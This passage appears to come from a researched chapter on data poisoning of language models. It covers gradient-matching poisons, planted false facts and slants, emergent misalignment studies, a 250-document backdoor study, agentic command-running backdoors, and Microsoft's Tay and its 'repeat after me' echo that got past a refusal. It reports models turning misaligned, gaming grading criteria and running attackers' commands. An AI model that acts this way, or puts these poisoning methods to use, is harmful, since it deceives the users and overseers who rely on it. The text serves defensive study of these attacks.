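Cosine similarity is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. In the earlier router example, the glowing answer had the gradient (2, 1) and the planted forum post had (3, 1), so their cosine similarity is 7 / (√5 × √10), or about 0.99. For the critical review it is −0.71. The calculation doesn't involve the meaning of z, so a text could have a gradient close to (2, 1) without mentioning routers.

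*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020) showed that barely visible changes to a small share of training images could make a newly trained network misclassify a chosen, unaltered test image. The attack was the first to do this to a then-modern network trained from scratch on the full ImageNet collection of photographs. The result comes from an older generation of models.

Text is harder, because an attacker can't change a word by 1 percent. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) still applied the method to the pre-training of language models, so that the owner of a dataset could prove that someone had trained on it. They chose random strings of tokens as a secret prompt and a secret response, then used a computer search to find other strings whose gradients matched that of the secret pair. They scattered these strings, which made up less than 0.005 percent of the tokens, through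 the training text, but left out the secret pair itself. Then they trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch and gave them the secret prompt.

To check for the secret, the researchers looked at the model's 20 likeliest next tokens. A random token has a chance of about 20 in 49,000 of being in an unpoisoned model's top 20. In the largest model, the secret tokens appeared there so often that the probability of this happening by chance was about 1 in 10⁵⁵. The test is easier to pass than it may sound, since a token in the top 20 counts even if the model would not have chosen it. Benchmark scores barely changed. On one set of easy science questions, the clean model scored 64.4 percent and the poisoned one 63.9 percent.

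Bouaziz and colleagues call this indirect poisoning because the training text doesn't contain the secret. The full sequence is absent, but the sample of poison they print contains pieces of it, including its last two words, "Hop Walter". These shared words can't fully explain why the models learned the secret, because models learned it far less well when they planted pairs of secret tokens in random text as a comparison.

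Even a light inspection would catch these examples. One contains the words "fulfil to a better the way to the authoritative East vs Adam", and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated every poisoned text as low quality. The attacker also had to know how the victim's software splits text into tokens and train a similar model first. Bouaziz and colleagues think further work could make such poison harder to notice. The number lists in the German experiment already come closer to looking harmless, since the user had asked for a list of numbers.

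### False facts and slanted opinions

An attacker who wants a model to repeat a claim can do without triggers and gradient calculations, and just plant the claim many times. Suppose n sentences in the training text name the inventor of some device, and k of them name the wrong person. If the model gives the wrong name a probability p, and the right name the rest, the total loss on those names is

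−k ln p − (n − k) ln(1 − p)

which is lowest when p = k/n. With 30 planted sentences against 3 genuine ones, the model that fits the text best gives the false name a probability of 91 percent. With 30 against 3,000, the figure is 1 percent. What matters is the planted share of the text on that subject, which may be large even when the share of the whole corpus is tiny. Obscure subjects are therefore the easiest to poison.

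A real model won't follow this formula exactly, because it also uses context. It may learn that the claim appears on one kind of website but not in encyclopedias, and then repeat the claim only in text that resembles those websites.

Poisoned examples can change a model's opinions in a similar way, except that there is no correct answer to check an opinion against. Graf and colleagues, for example, used planted comments to make a model favour one company over its rival. Fendley and colleagues describe a more selective version, in which the attacker picks out all the examples on a theme, such as political issues, and changes only the answers, so that the theme itself acts as the trigger. The attacker's goal can also be loose, such as getting the model to include an insult in its answer. Someone inspecting the finished model then has no fixed phrase to look for.

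A reviewer who reads poisoned training documents one at a time will see ordinary opinions or the kind of mistakes that are common on the web. Only the number of documents that agree is suspicious. Removing duplicates helps, because models memorise repeated text more readily, but it doesn't catch the same claim in different words. A reviewer can look up a false fact, but to detect a slant they have to decide how much praise of a company, for example, would be normal, and there may be no good baseline for that.

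### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example starts to behave badly on subjects the examples don't cover.

In a study reported in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 requests for computer code and their answers. Each answer contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. When asked about other things, the fine-tuned model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

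To measure this, a second model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, whether the answer is honest and well-meaning) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which kept gibberish out of the count. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the misalignment rates as 20 percent on eight selected questions and 6 percent on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The second figure is fairer because, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Betley's team chose the eight questions afterwards for their interesting answers.

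The study had two control groups of models. One was trained on the same requests, but with secure code as the answers. The other was trained on the same insecure code, but the users asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither group became broadly misaligned. The second control is more informative because the code is identical and only the apparent motive for writing it differs. This result suggests that the model learns something about the sort of assistant that would slip a flaw into someone's program without telling them.

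Later work has made that control less convincing. Dubiński and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, on the classroom version and got almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they worded the questions like the classroom requests, the rate rose to 7.1 percent, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o showed hardly any of this effect. Nadaf tested an open model with 14 billion parameters and found no sign that insecure code caused more misalignment than the classroom version. Insecure code produced 1.8 to 5.2 percent misaligned answers, and the classroom version produced 4.5 to 8.0 percent. The expected difference did appear in the gradients. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model slightly further toward misaligned answers than a step on the same code in a classroom setting. But a step on harmless chat pushed it further still,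 so the small difference is weak support for the idea about motives.

The effect also occurs with training data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, but did not get it with good advice. A GPT-4o model trained on bad car advice told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurd advice, and it is harder for reviewers to spot. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17 and 35 percent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4 percent after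 good advice.

The effect isn't universal either. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* says it was originally strongest in GPT-4o and one open coding model. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code. Only two became misaligned in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Vetter's models were much smaller, but all showed the effect. The most likely reason for the difference is the data, since bad advice also had more effect than insecure code in the OpenAI study, but the two teams also used different tests. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the misalignment comes late. On average, the models had learned 93 percent of the coding task at the last checkpoint before it appeared.

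The leading explanation is that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and that bad examples strengthen the unpleasant ones. Wang and colleagues found a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activity that is strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters. Amplifying it made a normal model give misaligned answers, and suppressing it improved misaligned models. Nadaf found a similar structure in a model before any bad fine-tuning and blocked it during training. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking a random structure of the same size made no difference. But the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment can't separate the broad effect from the narrow learning that caused it.

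Villainous characters in the pre-training text may supply the raw material for misalignment, but Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on web documents about domination and harmful agents did not reliably make models misaligned. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same documents did. They also note that language models wrote every dataset known to produce this effect. For now, then, fine-tuning sets, especially synthetic ones, are a greater concern than stories on the open web.

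Clean data can hide emergent misalignment much as it sharpens a backdoor. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the mix was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of the standard questions. But a model trained on only 20 percent insecure code gave them 22.3 percent of the time when an instruction told it to format its answer like code. In another test, they put poison into the recipes for fish dishes and left the other recipes alone. The model behaved normally until someone mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, and then 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned. In both cases, the model learned a trigger that nobody had chosen from the difference between the good and bad examples.

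A code scanner would find many of the flaws in the original insecure-code dataset, and a doctor could find the bad medical advice. A reviewer searching for violence, extremism or talk of harming people would miss both, because the examples don't contain the behaviour that the model shows after training. Linking the examples to that behaviour requires measuring how each one affects the model. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) tests whether the gradients of insecure-code examples align with those of the harmful answers.

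## How many poisoned examples an attack needs

Researchers long measured the size of a poisoning attack as a share of the training data. If an attacker needs to poison a fixed share, larger corpora are safer because the attacker has to supply more text. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) uses a share of 0.1 percent in most experiments, which would be a billion tokens in a corpus of a trillion. If the attacker instead needs a fixed number of documents, a larger corpus gives no protection and offers more places to put them.

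### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested which of the two is true. The AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran the study, and UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* called it the largest of its kind when it came out in October 2025.

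The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for making good use of a fixed computing budget, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

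The backdoor made a model write gibberish. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a short trigger and a run of random tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger at the end, and calculated the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so fluent text scores low and random text scores high. A perplexity of 50 means that a typical token had a probability of about 2 percent. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because by then the text was visibly degraded.

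No model reliably learned the backdoor from 100 poisoned documents, but models of every size learned it from 250, and by the end of training the trigger raised their perplexity by more than 200. The effect appeared after a model had trained on between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text it had processed by then. If anything, the smallest model learned most slowly. In the curves that Anthropic published for the runs with 250 documents, it began to respond to the trigger about three-quarters of the way through training, while the others began at 45 to 60 percent.

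The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. As a share of all the training text, that is

600M model: 420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035 percent

13B model: 420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016 percent

The first share is about 22 times the second, yet 250 documents were enough for both models.

Two sets of experiments that used less compute gave similar results. In one, the researchers took a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They varied the poison rate from 0.1 to 5 percent, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. The attack needed more examples when more of them were packed into the same batches. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data to learn a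 backdoor, and each batch produces only one step, however many poisoned examples it contains.

In the other set, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned ones required. But the extra examples were harmless instructions, and the number of harmful requests with refusals always matched the number of poisoned examples. The experiment shows that unrelated data doesn't dilute a backdoor, but it did not test the effect of a large surplus of refusals.

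### Shares, counts and medical misinformation

Corpus size may matter so little here because the attack, like planting a false fact, depends on the poisoned share of the relevant text. If the trigger is made up, all the text containing it is poisoned, whether the corpus has 12 billion tokens or 260 billion. But a bigger corpus usually contains more accurate pages about medicine, so the same number of pages making a false medical claim would be a smaller share of the text on the subject. Souly and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, their result applies to backdoors with rare triggers and much less to misinformation.

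The best-known misinformation experiment is the *Nature Medicine* study published in January 2025 by Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon at NYU Langone, and colleagues. Its poisoned models matched clean ones on standard benchmarks. According to NYU Langone, the researchers simulated an attack on the Pile and found that corrupting 0.001 percent of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* puts this at one million of 100 billion tokens, in 2,000 articles. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that harmful content rose by 4.8 percent. The researchers behind the experiment also built a checker that compares a model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9 percent of the malicious content, but NYU Langone's account gives no false positive rate.

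| Experiment | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | All tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 600M model | 250 | 420,000 | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| Souly and colleagues, 13B model | 250 | 420,000 | 260 billion | 0.00016% |
| *Nature Medicine* study | 2,000 | 1 million | 100 billion | 0.001% |

The medical attack used eight times as many documents as the gibberish attack but only a little over twice as many tokens, because its articles were shorter. It made up a smaller share of the training data than the gibberish attack on the 600M model, but about six times the share of the one on the 13B model. Converting between these measures requires knowing the length of the documents and the size of the corpus.

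Even then, the attacks had different effects. One made a model produce nonsense in response to a trigger, and the other made harmful statements somewhat more common for all users. The medical result also does not show whether a million poisoned tokens would still be enough in a corpus ten times as large, because the 0.001 percent figure comes from a single mix of poison and clean text.

For one kind of damage, the share clearly does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on randomly corrupted text with no trigger and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. Writing ε for the poison rate, they found that the relative increase in perplexity roughly follows

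Δ ≈ C ε^a

where C and a are constants fitted to the results. Simple calculus predicts that a is 2. A little poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, and near its lowest point the loss rises with the square of the distance moved. Halving the poison rate would then cut the damage to a quarter. In the trained models, however, a wasn't a whole number, and both constants drifted during training and rose with model size.

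Halder and colleagues think the reason may be rare, extreme examples that carry a lot of information. In their simplified model, which can be solved exactly, a number q describes how quickly examples become rarer as they get more extreme. The exponent is q/(q + 2) when the amount of data keeps pace with the model's size, and 2 − 2/q when data is plentiful. If q is 4, ten times as much poison does about 5 times the damage in the first case and 32 times in the second. The link between this simplified model and real language models is still a hypothesis. Either way, adding clean text does reduce general damage of this kind.

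### More harmful behaviour and larger models

A model that outputs gibberish is a nuisance, and this behaviour may be unusually easy to teach. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more complex behaviour, such as writing flawed code or ignoring safety limits, which earlier work found harder to produce by poisoning.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous attack, a backdoor that made an agent run a program of the attacker's choosing. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch and turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. One trigger was a rare string of symbols. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which an innocent user might well supply.

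With 250 documents, the backdoor never worked. This wasn't an exact repeat of Souly's earlier study, because these documents averaged only about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained an eighth as much poison. But 2,500 documents, which contain slightly more poison than Souly's 250, also had little effect. The 4B model then ran the command for 1.4 percent of prompts containing the rare string. At a poison rate of 0.1 percent, or about 500,000 documents, it ran the command for 10.5 percent of prompts containing the rare string and 92.7 percent of those containing the company name.

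These percentages overstate how often a single attempt succeeds, because a prompt counts as a success if the agent runs the command at least once in 32 attempts. An agent with a 2 percent chance of running it per attempt would score 48 percent if the attempts were independent. Per attempt, the 4B model ran the command 1.8 percent of the time with the rare string and 50.9 percent of the time with the company name, and the second rate is still alarming for an agent that handles many requests a day.

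The results don't make clear whether this backdoor needs a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the corpus. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the success rates were 0.6 percent for the smallest model, 20.8 percent for the middle one and 0.8 percent for the largest, each trained on a corpus suited to its size. A fixed-number rule would predict similar rates. But each of these is a single run, and three repeats of the 4B model at the higher rate ranged from 3.8 to 20 percent. The wording of the poison also made a large difference. With the company name, documents that expressed the same association in another way reached only 3.2 percent, compared with 92.7 percent. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one easy backdoor and one type of document, and defenders shouldn't treat it as a safety threshold for anything else.

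The models in all these experiments are also small by commercial standards. The 520-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier might need 11 trillion training tokens, so 250 of Souly's documents would make up one token in 26 million, compared with one in about 620,000 in the 13B experiment. Extending the result that far is a guess, but the trends so far give no reason to think that size protects a model. Souly and colleagues found roughly equal success at every size. Hu and colleagues gave all three of their models the same 100 billion tokens, and success with the company name rose from 13.1 percent in the smallest model to 51.9 percent in the next and 92.7 percent in the largest. Zhang and colleagues found larger models more vulnerable to a backdoor that made them repeat private instructions, but saw no clear pattern for their other attacks.

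### Whether later training removes the poison

Souly and colleagues tested the gibberish backdoor straight after pre-training. They didn't check whether it survives the fine-tuning and safety training that models go through before people use them.

A year earlier, Zhang and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1 percent of the text poisoned. They then trained the models on good answers and on pairs of better and worse answers. Three of the four attacks they tried still worked after this further training. One used a trigger to make models write gibberish, which succeeded in up to 100 percent of tests. Another used a trigger to make models leak their instructions, and in all but the smallest it worked better than an ordinary extraction attack. The third had no trigger and left models measurably biased to favour certain products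 or false claims. The gibberish attack worked even when only 0.001 percent of the text was poisoned.

Only the attack meant to switch off a model's safety training failed. Poisoned models were no more likely than clean ones to give harmful answers, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complicated pattern. Evan Hubinger and colleagues had found earlier in 2024 that backdoors can survive safety training, but they planted theirs by fine-tuning a finished model on large amounts of malicious data, which takes much more control over training than an outsider has.

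Hu and colleagues found that later training barely weakened the attack. The company-name backdoor in the 4B model worked on 92.0 percent of prompts after fine-tuning on examples, 91.3 percent after preference training and 92.7 percent after a final round of practice on computer tasks. Right after pre-training, it had worked on an average of only 30.2 percent because the model hadn't yet learned the format in which agents receive requests, so a developer who tested it then would have underestimated the problem.

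Opinions planted without a trigger seem to fade more. Fine-tuning removed most of the slant that Graf and colleagues had planted in their 1.3-billion-parameter model, though about 40 percent of it survived in one with 65 million parameters. More pre-training on clean text can also weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues saw this happen slowly when they trained the German-switching model for at least 1,700 more steps without poison. The speed depended on how they had arranged the poisoned examples, but they compared only three arrangements and drew no rule from them.

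Later training removes the effects of some poisoning, but the best-documented backdoors survive it, so a developer also has to test the finished model.

### Why adding clean data is not a remedy

Souly's results suggest that a company that can't find the poisoned examples gains little protection against a backdoor by diluting them with clean data. Diluting them can even strengthen the attack. Clarke and colleagues' model learned to answer Michael in German only after they added clean number lists to the poisoned ones. They also varied the share of poisoned lists while keeping the total at 30,000. The model answered 58.7 percent of Michael's prompts in German when 9,000 of the lists (30 percent) were poisoned, and none when all of them were.

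The contrast is even starker with more clean data. Among 100,000 clean lists, about 500 poisoned ones were enough for the model to start learning the backdoor, while 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones produced German in at most 4 percent of answers. Longer training doesn't explain this. The researchers trained a model on 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as their largest mixture took, and it still never answered in German. (Another model, Gemma, did learn from poison alone, but needed about 50,000 lists.)

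Those experiments relied on hidden signals between two copies of the same model, which an outside attacker might struggle to arrange. In one of the experiments that did not use such signals, the poison was 600 requests from a user named Michael for the name of a bird, answered with now-obsolete names from an 1838 book. A model trained only on these examples adopted a 19th-century persona in 8.1 percent of its answers to Michael. When the researchers added 20,000 similar requests from other users, answered with names still in use, the figure rose to 71.9 percent. A language model graded the answers, and the researchers found its grading lenient.

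The researchers saw a smaller effect with misaligned behaviour. In the poisoned examples, a model gamed the criteria for a task under an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. Developers sometimes add such instructions so that the model links the bad behaviour to the instruction and behaves well without it. After training on 970 of these examples, a model gave misaligned answers to 6.7 percent of general questions under the same instruction, up from 4.3 percent before training. When they replaced 80 percent of the examples with clean ones, the rate rose to 15.7 percent, even though only about 194 poisoned examples remained. These are the highest rates each run reached.

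Clean data doesn't always have this effect. In the last experiment, the rate was only 6.0 percent when the clean data was maths problems, which don't resemble the poison. The German backdoor weakened again when there was so much clean data that the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a backdoor planted through human preference data failed when less than about 5 percent of the data was poisoned. A developer who doesn't know what the poison looks like can't tell which of these cases applies.

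Removing poison is more dependable, though a filter may have to catch nearly all of it. In the gibberish experiments 100 documents were too few and 250 were enough, so a filter would have had to let through no more than about 100. If the attacker plants N documents, the recall it needs is

1 − 100/N

which is 60 percent for 250 documents, 96 percent for 2,500 and 99.6 percent for 25,000. (At such low poison rates, most of what the filter flags will be clean.) The company doesn't know N, but it can keep N down by limiting how much text any one outsider can get into the corpus.

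## What happened to Microsoft's Tay in March 2016

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016 and withdrew it about 16 hours later. Tay is the usual example of data poisoning in a real product, and NIST's taxonomy lists it as the first. Two people who examined its tweets that week concluded that the worst ones had nothing to do with learning. The surviving evidence supports their conclusion about those tweets, but it doesn't settle whether users also changed what Tay wrote to other people.

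### What Microsoft built

The name Tay was short for "thinking about you", according to Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a University of Texas teaching case. Tay imitated a 19-year-old American girl, and Microsoft aimed it at people aged 18 to 24. Microsoft's research division and Bing search team developed it, according to WGBH's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016). People could also talk to it on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. A spokeswoman called it entertainment but said Microsoft would use whatever it learned in future products, according to a news report quoted in the security blog flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016).

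Tay followed XiaoIce, a chatbot Microsoft launched in China in May 2014. On the day of Tay's release, Fortune (2016) reported that XiaoIce was talking with 15 million people on the social network Weibo. Two days later, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, wrote in the company's apology, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), that XiaoIce had about 40 million users.

*The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) describes how the Chinese bot worked two years after Tay. XiaoIce had a huge store of messages paired with replies, taken from public websites and its own chats. When a user wrote something, the software searched the store for up to 400 possible replies. It added as many as 20 written by a neural network that Microsoft had trained on the same store, along with sentences from lectures and news reports, and then ranked them all. By 2018, 70 percent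 of XiaoIce's replies came from its own past conversations.

If a user gets abusive text into such a store, other users could receive it word for word through the search, or in altered form after the network trains on it. To prevent this, Microsoft added a filter that discards pairs with inappropriate content, personal information or spelling mistakes, and replies that don't suit XiaoIce's character. Nobody outside the company can say how much of this design Tay shared.

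Microsoft said little about Tay. It had trained the bot on anonymised "public data" and asked improvisational comedians to help design it. According to Fortune, Tay would also record its conversations to adapt its speech to each person. Microsoft's website said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Kati London, a Microsoft researcher, had said almost the same thing in an interview before the launch, according to BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*. People who think Tay learned its abuse from users rely heavily on these two remarks.

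### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Tay posted its first tweet at 12:14 p.m. UTC (8:14 a.m. in New York), according to the timestamp encoded in the tweet's ID. TechCabal's *Microsoft created an AI bot* (2016) gives the time as 1:14 p.m., evidently in Lagos time, since TechCabal is a Nigerian site.

Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science at George Mason University, reconstructed much of the rest of the day on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). A thread about Tay opened at 11:00 a.m. on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan whose members enjoy provoking mainstream targets. They spent hours baiting the bot more or less at random, with no sign that they knew how it worked. Some of the answers amused them, but Thomas found no evidence that they had corrupted it.

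At about 16:50, a Twitter user stumbled on a command, "repeat after me", that let anyone dictate Tay's next message word for word. Five minutes later, someone posted instructions and an example on /pol/. Thomas does not give a time zone. If the times are Eastern, Tay had been running for about eight and a half hours when the user found the command; if they are Pacific, it had been running for about eleven and a half. Readers of /pol/ then had somewhere between four and seven and a half hours to use the command before Microsoft withdrew the bot.

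BuzzFeed News describes one user who tried to get Tay to make an anti-Semitic remark. Tay replied that it was not one to comment on such things, but it made the remark when the user switched to "repeat after me". Users also exploited a feature that circled a face in a photograph and added a caption. The feature had produced a harmless joke about Donald Trump, and users gave it a picture of Hitler.

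By the next morning, screenshots of Tay's tweets had spread widely. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, reported that Tay had denied the Holocaust, blamed George W. Bush for the September 11 attacks and directed a sexual insult at a game developer. Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) reproduces the tweet with which Tay had signed off, about needing sleep after so many conversations. Microsoft deleted many of the offensive messages.

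New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) counts over 96,000 tweets by Tay in 16 hours. Neff and Nagy (2016), who studied how people interacted with the bot, put the total at more than 93,000. On either count, Tay averaged about 100 tweets a minute, too many for one person to read as they appeared.

### Microsoft's explanations

Microsoft gave three explanations in two days, two of them on Thursday, March 24. Ingram reported that Microsoft told Business Insider that Tay was a machine-learning project and that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". Microsoft also blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", in a statement quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. The first statement suggests that Tay had learned to respond inappropriately, while the second suggests that people had misused a feature.

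Lee apologised on Friday, writing that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". Microsoft had added filters to the bot, stress-tested it and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but had overlooked this one. Lee took full responsibility and said Tay would return only when the company was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent.

Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, had already mocked the word "coordinated" when Microsoft used it on Thursday, since people don't need a plan to post rude things at a chatbot. Thomas's timeline suggests that both were partly right. For most of the day people acted on their own. After 16:55 they shared a method that worked, though there is no evidence that anyone directed them.

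Lee wrote that engineers were fixing a "specific vulnerability", which fits a faulty command better than a gradual corruption of training data. But he also wrote that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people", which fits the learning explanation. He didn't mention "repeat after me" or say whether Tay had stored its users' messages, how soon it could reuse them, or how many of the offensive tweets users had dictated. Microsoft could probably have answered all of these questions from its logs.

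On March 30 Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. The bot posted about smoking cannabis, then got stuck telling someone to slow down and take a rest, several times a second. Each of these tweets included Tay's own username, so they filled the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. This looks like an ordinary software fault rather than an attack. Microsoft took Tay down again and made the account private. It said it would bring the bot back once it was safe, but in December 2016 it released a successor called Zo instead. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, later said Tay had greatly influenced the company's approach to AI.

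### The case for learning

Tay's failure was data poisoning only if users' messages became part of the data it used for later replies to other people. The poisoning would then be indiscriminate, because the abuse appeared without a trigger. A command that only makes Tay repeat a message does not change that data.

*ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US non-profit MITRE maintains, lists the episode as case AML.CS0009, "Tay Poisoning". According to MITRE, Tay trained on its conversations, and 4chan users exploited this by using the "repeat after me" command to feed it racist language. This skewed Tay's dataset until the bot repeated the language, unprompted, to innocent users. MITRE classifies the technique as *Poison Training Data*.

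That would be a clear case of poisoning, but the evidence for it is thin. An earlier version of the entry, on the *Case Studies Page* of a predecessor to the catalogue, concluded that users had poisoned the training data but did not mention the command. It cited a magazine article and Lee's apology, and the apology did not mention training data. MITRE later added the command and kept the conclusion.

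*Subverting AI's Intellect*, from the IT auditors' association ISACA, and *Why Are We Concerned About Poisoning Attacks?*, an eCampusOntario textbook chapter, also give Tay as a real-world example of poisoning. Repeating the claim doesn't independently confirm it, and the reports from the time are less conclusive than the later summaries. BuzzFeed News wrote that Tay had absorbed the abuse and begun to produce it unaided, but many of the article's most striking examples follow the command. Walker reasoned from London's remark that if Tay learned from conversation, it must have drawn on the racist messages when answering other people. But London was describing, before the launch, what the bot was supposed to do, so the remark can't show what Tay actually did during its 16 hours online.

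How Tay learned, if it did, also matters because it determines how soon the messages could have affected its replies. They could hardly have changed its weights before the shutdown if Microsoft retrained the bot on batches of conversations every night or every week, but Tay could have reused them within minutes if it saved exchanges in a searchable store, as XiaoIce does.

### The case for an echo

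Thomas initially described the episode as poisoning, writing in the first version of the blog post that dictated text entered Tay's language system, where the bot could reuse and recombine it. Thomas withdrew this claim in an update after searching for examples and finding none. Tay seemed to have posted each dictated message once, and people then spread it through retweets and screenshots.

Davi Ottenheimer, whose discoveries had led Thomas to the command, goes further in the flyingpenguin post and argues that users "backdoored" Tay and taught it nothing. He uses the word in its older sense of an unguarded way into a piece of software. Ottenheimer analysed tens of thousands of tweets and found that users had dictated almost all of the objectionable ones. Attackers had cropped their screenshots to hide the command, so Tay appeared to have composed the tweets itself.

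"Almost always" is imprecise, and Ottenheimer published only a small sample, which the post describes as not random. The post also claims that The Verge, a technology news site, searched the tweets and reached the same conclusion. In the text of that article carried by Zeus News, The Verge claimed only that "many" of the nastiest tweets were copies. It added, as Thomas notes, that some of the odder ones had come unprompted.

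The user who couldn't get an anti-Semitic remark from Tay until they used the command is better evidence for the echo. If a day of abuse had changed Tay's replies in general, that user should have needed the command less. A single refusal can't prove much, because Microsoft had apparently written fixed answers for some sensitive subjects. Thomas points to one about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the games industry. But the exchange shows that the command got around a safeguard that had worked a moment earlier.

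The origin of the command is less clear. Thomas's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (Exploring Possibility Space, 2016) traced it to ALICE, a free chatbot program that matches a user's words to handwritten rules. A set of ALICE rules from 2001 covers both "repeat this" and "repeat after me", and answers the latter with a refusal to play word games. When Thomas tried both commands on a public version of the bot, "repeat this" produced an echo and "repeat after me" produced only three dots. This shows that echo commands had existed for years, but it is weak evidence that Tay used ALICE. Ottenheimer calls it "scientific proof", which is far too strong. Thomas acknowledges having no access to Tay's code and possibly being wrong.

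Thomas guesses that developers had used the command for testing and forgot to remove it. It may equally have been an intended feature. BuzzFeed News calls it a game, and Ingram writes that Microsoft designed Tay to repeat users' statements to keep them talking, as chatbots had done since the 1990s. According to Ottenheimer, Tay replied to the command that it would do its best to copy and paste, which sounds more like a joke for the public than part of a developer's tool.

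An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay at an early stage, wrote that it was not AI but a search engine. Nobody has confirmed who the commenter was. The commenter said that blaming Tay made as much sense as blaming Google for an offensive result after a "googlebomb", a campaign to push a chosen page up the search results. Thomas welcomed the remark as support, but the comparison counts against his view, because people googlebomb a search engine by changing the material it searches.

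Both accounts could be true if Tay, like XiaoIce, saved its own replies and searched them later. When a user told Tay to repeat a message, Tay would echo it at once and also save it as one of its own replies. This would poison the stored data, because Tay might later send the message to a stranger. XiaoIce's filter is meant to catch such text, but Tay's may have been weaker or missing. This is only a possibility. Thomas looked for dictated text that Tay had reused and found none, though Microsoft had by then deleted many of the tweets.

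### The tweets that nobody dictated

The best-documented unprompted tweet is about the comedian Ricky Gervais. When a user asked whether Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, whom it called the inventor of atheism. Thomas found the thread in Google's cache, and nobody had used the command just before the reply. According to a press report that flyingpenguin quotes, the reply came at the end of a long and fairly dull conversation.

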